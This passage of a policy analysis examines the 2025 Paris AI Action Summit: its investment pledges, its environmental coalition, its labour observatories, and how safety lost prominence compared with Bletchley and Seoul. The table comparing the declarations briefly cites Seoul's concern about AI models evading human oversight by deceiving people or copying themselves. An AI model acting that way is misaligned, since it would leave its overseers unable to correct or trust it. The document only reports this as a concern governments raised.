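Results published in the wider network's own name are hard to find. The laboratories' first annual report, which Kumar wrote, reviews other people's research and surveys the five members about their interests, but has no new findings on how AI affects work. The observatories met in Paris on 11 February 2026, the first anniversary of the summit's final day. The programme, *AI & the World of Work* (2026), scheduled an ILO official to review the network's first year and speakers from Germany, Britain, Italy, Brazil and France to present their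 observatories' findings. It also listed OECD studies on generative AI in small firms and ILO studies on AI in personnel management, but both organisations were researching AI and work before the network existed.

France also drew up a pledge for companies, the Ministry of Labour's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025). Its six objectives are consulting workers' representatives, training, health and safety, non-discrimination, privacy, and sharing AI's benefits along supply chains. An international working group was to propose a short list of indicators by September 2025. Companies would then assess themselves, and their combined results could go to the 2026 G7 summit in France. The indicators matter because the text includes no penalty for a company that signs and does nothing, and without indicators nobody could compare companies' self-assessments.

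### Does the coalition conflict with the building plans?

The main objection to the coalition is that France launched a voluntary effort to measure AI's environmental impact the same week it celebrated €109 billion of pledges, mostly for data centres. Nothing in the coalition's rules could slow or change those projects. The complaint that sustainability has come second extends beyond France. *The AI boom sidelined sustainability. Two researchers want to change that* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Sasha Luccioni and Boris Gamazaychikov had founded a group to help organisations make measurably more sustainable choices about AI. They had led AI sustainability work at Hugging Face and Salesforce, both founding members of the coalition.

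The expansion is large enough for the objection to matter. French projects with both a site and a grid commitment totalled 5.8 GW in January 2026. Running at full power all year, they would use about 51 TWh, or 11% of the worldwide growth in data centre electricity use that the IEA expects between 2025 and 2030. Recently connected French data centres use 20% of the capacity they requested. At that rate, the projects would use about 10 TWh, or 2% of the expected growth.

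#### France's low-carbon electricity

One reply is that France is a better place than most to run these computers. The IEA expects data centres' emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2035, which implies roughly 175 million tonnes now, or about 360 grams per kilowatt-hour. France's grid runs mainly on nuclear and hydroelectric power and emits a few tens of grams per kilowatt-hour. If the Fouju campus ran at full power all year, it would cause emissions of about 4.4 million tonnes at the world rate and around a tenth of that, or less, at the French rate.

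Whether the world gains depends on what would have happened otherwise. While chips are scarce, a chip installed in France is probably unavailable to sites elsewhere, perhaps including American ones where developers plan to burn gas. The IEA expects the worst shortage, in memory, to last until at least the end of 2027, but Fouju isn't due to open until early 2028. Once the shortage eases, French data centres are more likely to add to the world's total than to replace sites elsewhere. They would also use low-carbon power that France could export or use to replace oil and gas at home.

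The reply works for France but not necessarily for the rest of Europe, where much of InvestAI's €200 billion is supposed to go. It also deals only with electricity, whereas the coalition, in its vision, asks for an assessment of everything from mining to waste. By that standard, a clean grid answers only part of the objection, though probably the largest part for the climate.

#### Savings from AI

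Supporters of the coalition's second aim can argue that AI will save more energy than it uses. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules (some 3,600 TWh) a year by 2035. That is about 3% of the world's final energy consumption, and nearly four times the electricity that data centres are expected to use in 2030. But the estimate assumes that energy companies and industry, which are adopting AI slowly, will overcome a lack of skills and data. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* also uses the IEA's data to contrast the data centres being built now with savings that are mostly still hypothetical.

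#### Measurement before rules

The other reply is that governments need agreed measurements before they can write sensible rules. The IEA's difficulties support this. If its analysts have to work out Amazon's electricity use from water figures, a regulator would struggle to set a fair limit on the energy a model may use. Methods also differ on questions such as how to divide a data centre's consumption among the models that run there, or whether to count the energy used to make the chips.

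But the IEA's main request is for companies to disclose more, and a voluntary coalition can't make them do so, especially those that haven't joined. Some rules also don't have to wait for new standards. Standards for the energy efficiency of data centres existed before the summit, and UNEP was already using them for a buyers' guide. A meter at the grid connection records a site's total consumption, even if it is hard to divide that total among particular models. A government that offers developers faster grid connections, as France did that week, could require them to publish the meter reading in return.

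## Did these announcements turn the summit away from safety?

Safety got much less attention in Paris than at Bletchley or Seoul, but the investment announcements were probably not the main reason. France had renamed the event by May 2024, and EU governments approved the closing statement three days before Macron announced the €109 billion total.

### Safety work that was due by Paris

In Seoul, governments and companies had made the Paris summit the deadline for three pieces of safety work. One was the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI. Roughly 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the report and published it on 29 January 2025. In a press release from the UK government, the French AI minister, Clara Chappaz, called safety "a crucial foundation for building trust and fostering adoption". The report had a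 small role at the summit. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI safety researcher who attended, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that discussion of it took place in a back room.

Sixteen AI companies had also promised to publish safety frameworks, which explain how a company will identify and manage severe risks from its models. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, says many of them did. But none presented its framework on the summit stage, where companies talked about innovation and showed new products. The frameworks were presented in hotels around Paris instead. In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet complained that the official programme included no follow-up on the companies' promises.

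The third piece of work was the governments' own plan, made by ministers in Seoul, to identify the point at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The Paris statement doesn't mention any such proposals or the International AI Safety Report.

The Paris summit therefore helped safety work more by giving it a deadline than through the meeting itself. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Singh and Verdier reported that a preparatory working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil-society organisations had met for seven months, and that its subjects included safety frameworks. However, the summit set no new deadlines for safety work.

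### The three declarations compared

The change is easiest to see in what governments signed. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, the signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, collects the Seoul texts, including a ministerial statement with more specific warnings. The table compares both with the Paris statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada.

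| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | Deliberate misuse and loss of control, with particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | Help with making chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves | None |
| Requests to developers | Test models for safety; be open about plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities | Assess, prevent and remedy harm; be accountable and transparent | None; signatories "note" earlier voluntary commitments |
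| Follow-up on safety | Joint research, national policies based on risk, another meeting in 2024 | Proposals on severe-risk thresholds and the final scientific report before Paris; cooperation among safety institutes | Further work on information integrity and transparency, with no dates; support for a planned UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI |
| Participants | 28 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |

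The Paris statement uses the word "safety" four times, once in the name of the Bletchley summit, and praises the two earlier summits for advancing cooperation on it. CSIS therefore went slightly too far in writing that AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. But the statement uses the word "risks" only once, about information integrity. It deals with other possible harms, such as market concentration and unequal access to AI, but does not mention that governments had worried about AI-assisted weapons or loss of control.

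The need for agreement among 58 countries may only partly excuse the weak language. CSIS notes that the size of the summit made consensus much harder, but 22 of the Paris signatories, including China and India, had already accepted stronger wording at Bletchley. France could also have offered a second text to a smaller group, as South Korea and Britain did when they co-chaired the Seoul summit. There, leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed one declaration, and ministers from a larger group agreed another.

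#### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

Six of the 28 Bletchley countries are missing from the Paris list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only the British and American absences attracted much attention.

The US declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reported that the US disliked the emphasis on multilateral action and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

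Britain said the statement was too weak. In a written answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister Lord Vallance said the government agreed with much of it, but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. He had also been asked whether Britain would suggest amendments, and he named none. When a member of the House of Lords asked in April which words the government had wanted removed, Vallance offered to write to her with the details, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025).

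Some observers suspected that Britain was following Washington. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that Downing Street denied this, but the trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with the US. Britain's stated reason is at least consistent with the declaration, which contains nothing about national security. Britain's support for the Coalition for Sustainable AI also suggests that, unlike the US, it had no general objection to the environmental part of the agenda.

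### Four views of the new agenda

#### The safety critics

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement published by the company. He thanked the French government and praised companies' safety plans, but said that governments should enforce transparency about those plans and help measure the risks, including through outside evaluators. He thought this was urgent because he expected AI systems comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. If he was right, there would be only a few more summits at which to prepare, since they were held about once a year.

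Besides safety, Amodei wanted the summit to pay more attention to keeping democracies ahead in AI and to economic disruption. The summit did address economic disruption through its observatories on work, but he wanted governments to follow these with policies for sharing AI's benefits.

Ó hÉigeartaigh made a stronger case for keeping the summits narrow. He argued in his RUSI article that the UN, the OECD and other bodies were already working on the wider social questions, whereas Bletchley had been unique in taking seriously the possibility that companies would succeed in building artificial general intelligence. Adding employment to a summit's agenda therefore duplicated existing work, while dropping extreme risks left a gap. The safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report could fill part of that gap by continuing outside the summits, but neither could replace a meeting at which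 heads of government had to take a position.

The critics disagreed about what to do next. Amodei wanted his three issues at the top of the next summit's agenda. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought trying to refocus the summits on safety would be a mistake, and preferred separate talks on safety and security. Campos and Touzet suggested giving future summits two tracks, one for the most advanced AI and one for its public benefits.

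#### The organisers

Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, did not deny that the emphasis had changed. "We don't want to spend our time talking only about the risks", she said in The News International's *Experts warn of AI loss of control, urge regulation*. Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action* quotes her as saying the name changed partly because safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks". Safety would remain part of the theme of trust.

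The best argument for this agenda was that safety rules could protect the dominant, mostly American, AI developers from competition. Pouget (2024), in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, traced it to a report by the French government's AI commission, which Bouverot had co-chaired. The report suggested that fears about advanced AI were being used to justify such barriers. One of its examples was a US order that made computing providers tell the government when foreigners trained powerful models, which the commission saw as a way to slow foreign competitors and spy on them. Countries with small AI industries could also see missing out on AI as a more immediate problem than losing control of it.

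That is a good reason for such countries to look closely at who writes the rules, but it doesn't show that the risks are small. Bouverot and Bengio disagreed about how much evidence governments need before they act on those risks. Before the summit, Bouverot said that there was no current evidence that AI could escape human control, and that she wanted to work from whatever scientific consensus existed. Bengio argued that the possible harm was severe enough to justify precautions without a consensus.

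Macron called for less red tape but also defended regulation, saying "We need these rules for AI to move forward". Still, the programme makes it hard to argue that safety kept its place. Banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to Campos and Touzet, and Ó hÉigeartaigh reported that delegates heard existential risk dismissed as science fiction from the opening address onwards. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy (2025) supported the change, which he thought went well beyond adding themes, and welcomed a chance to marginalise "the so-called existential risks of AI" once and for all.

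#### The US vice president

JD Vance wanted a larger change than France did. He told the summit that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. His main points in the speech, transcribed in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), were that American AI should remain the world's standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI should be free of ideological bias, and that it should create jobs. The Spectator's *Read* quotes his line that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety".

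Vance's most substantial argument resembled the French commission's. He said restrictions would unfairly benefit established companies because small firms find it harder to pay for compliance. His examples included the EU's rules on online content and personal data, which apply to very many businesses. The argument is weaker against rules for the most advanced models, which few companies can afford to build. Ó hÉigeartaigh made a similar point when he suggested that the US might accept cooperation on safety more easily if its scope stayed narrow.

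#### Civil society

Many civil-society groups had different complaints. Before the summit, more than 100 organisations signed a joint statement on AI's environmental and human costs. Homo Digitalis' *We sign a common CSO statement for the AI Summit* lists five demands, including phasing out fossil fuels, responsible supply chains and "bringing computing within limits". None of the five mentions weapons or loss of control. Groups that wanted limits on computing had reason to object to the pledges themselves, whether or not they took time from safety.

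Müller and Spielkamp run AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies how automated systems affect people. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, they criticized the billion-dollar promises and Big Tech's presence, but they also thought that AI's sustainability had become a lasting subject of international politics. The broader agenda thus gave them something they wanted.

Other campaigners shared the safety critics' concerns. CSIS reported that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, urged countries not to sign the statement.

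### What caused the change?

#### The pledges

The pledges could have displaced safety by taking up leaders' time and press coverage. They did take up leaders' time, since Macron and von der Leyen both presented them in speeches at the summit. Campos and Touzet called the summit a "successful fundraiser".

The evidence on news coverage is weaker. CSIS found that news about the declaration focused on the countries that refused to sign it, while MacCarthy thought most coverage was about innovation defeating regulation. Neither identified the pledges as the main story, though neither counted articles.

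The dates also make it unlikely that the announcements changed the statement. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), EU governments finished approving the statement at 19:09 on 6 February. The 27 EU countries make up nearly half of the national signatories. The French presidency announced the UAE campus the same day, but Macron's investment total and InvestAI came later. The statement contains no investment figures.

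French officials must have known that large pledges were coming, so the wish to attract investors could have shaped the agenda well before the announcements. CSIS observed that the size of the event served France's aim of attracting investment. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*, the political scientist Rob Reich listed France's AI ambitions first among three causes of the move from safety to opportunity. On this account, France's ambitions led to both the pledges and the new agenda.

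#### Decisions made in 2024

The documents best support the explanation that the agenda had changed before the announcements. The leaders' declaration from Seoul, dated 21 May 2024, treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals and calls the next meeting the "AI Action Summit". Ministers in Seoul also encouraged energy-efficient chips and environmentally friendly data centres. In July 2024, more than six months before Macron's announcement, Pouget wrote that France had "deprioritized" the risks from the most advanced systems.

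The Seoul summit is only part of the explanation. Governments there added subjects to the agenda but also made their warnings about severe risks more detailed. The Paris organisers kept the added subjects and left out the warnings. Nothing in the Seoul agenda required that omission, which was a choice by France and the countries that negotiated the text with it.

#### Pressure from the United States

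France chose the new name and themes when the US government strongly supported the Bletchley approach, so American policy cannot explain them. Donald Trump returned to office only three weeks before the summit.

US pressure might explain some of the statement's wording. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in the Times that the US had insisted on no references to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The Paris statement refers to both the environment and the UN, so the organisers ignored at least two of these demands, and the US did not sign. They did leave out existential risk, but French officials had their own reasons for doing so. Drafts from before Trump's inauguration could show whether the statement ever contained stronger language on safety.

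Competition is harder to separate from French ambition. Stargate and a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which rivalled one of OpenAI's best, gave European leaders more reason to talk about catching up. Campos and Touzet feared that the resulting investment race would increase the risks. The French pledges had probably added little to those risks by December 2026, since few of the promised computers were running.

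### The New Delhi summit

Investment was prominent again when India hosted the next summit in February 2026. Microsoft said it was on track to spend $50 billion by the end of the decade on bringing AI to lower-income countries, and the Indian government planned to add more than 20,000 AI chips to the 38,000 in its national programme. An accompanying expo had more than 300 exhibitors. Some critics complained that the hosts had treated the summit mainly as a trade event, and others had made a similar complaint about Paris.

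Safety remained on the agenda as one subject among several. One of seven working groups dealt with "safe and trusted AI", and experts published a second International AI Safety Report beforehand. The United States withheld its support from that report. American policy by then directly obstructed one of the main products of the Bletchley process, which it had not done when France set the Paris agenda.

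The investment announcements at the New Delhi summit suggest that such announcements are becoming a regular part of these summits, but India had co-chaired the Paris summit, so New Delhi is not independent evidence of a trend. Switzerland is due to host the summit in Geneva in 2027, and the UAE, which made the largest pledge in Paris, is due to host in 2028.
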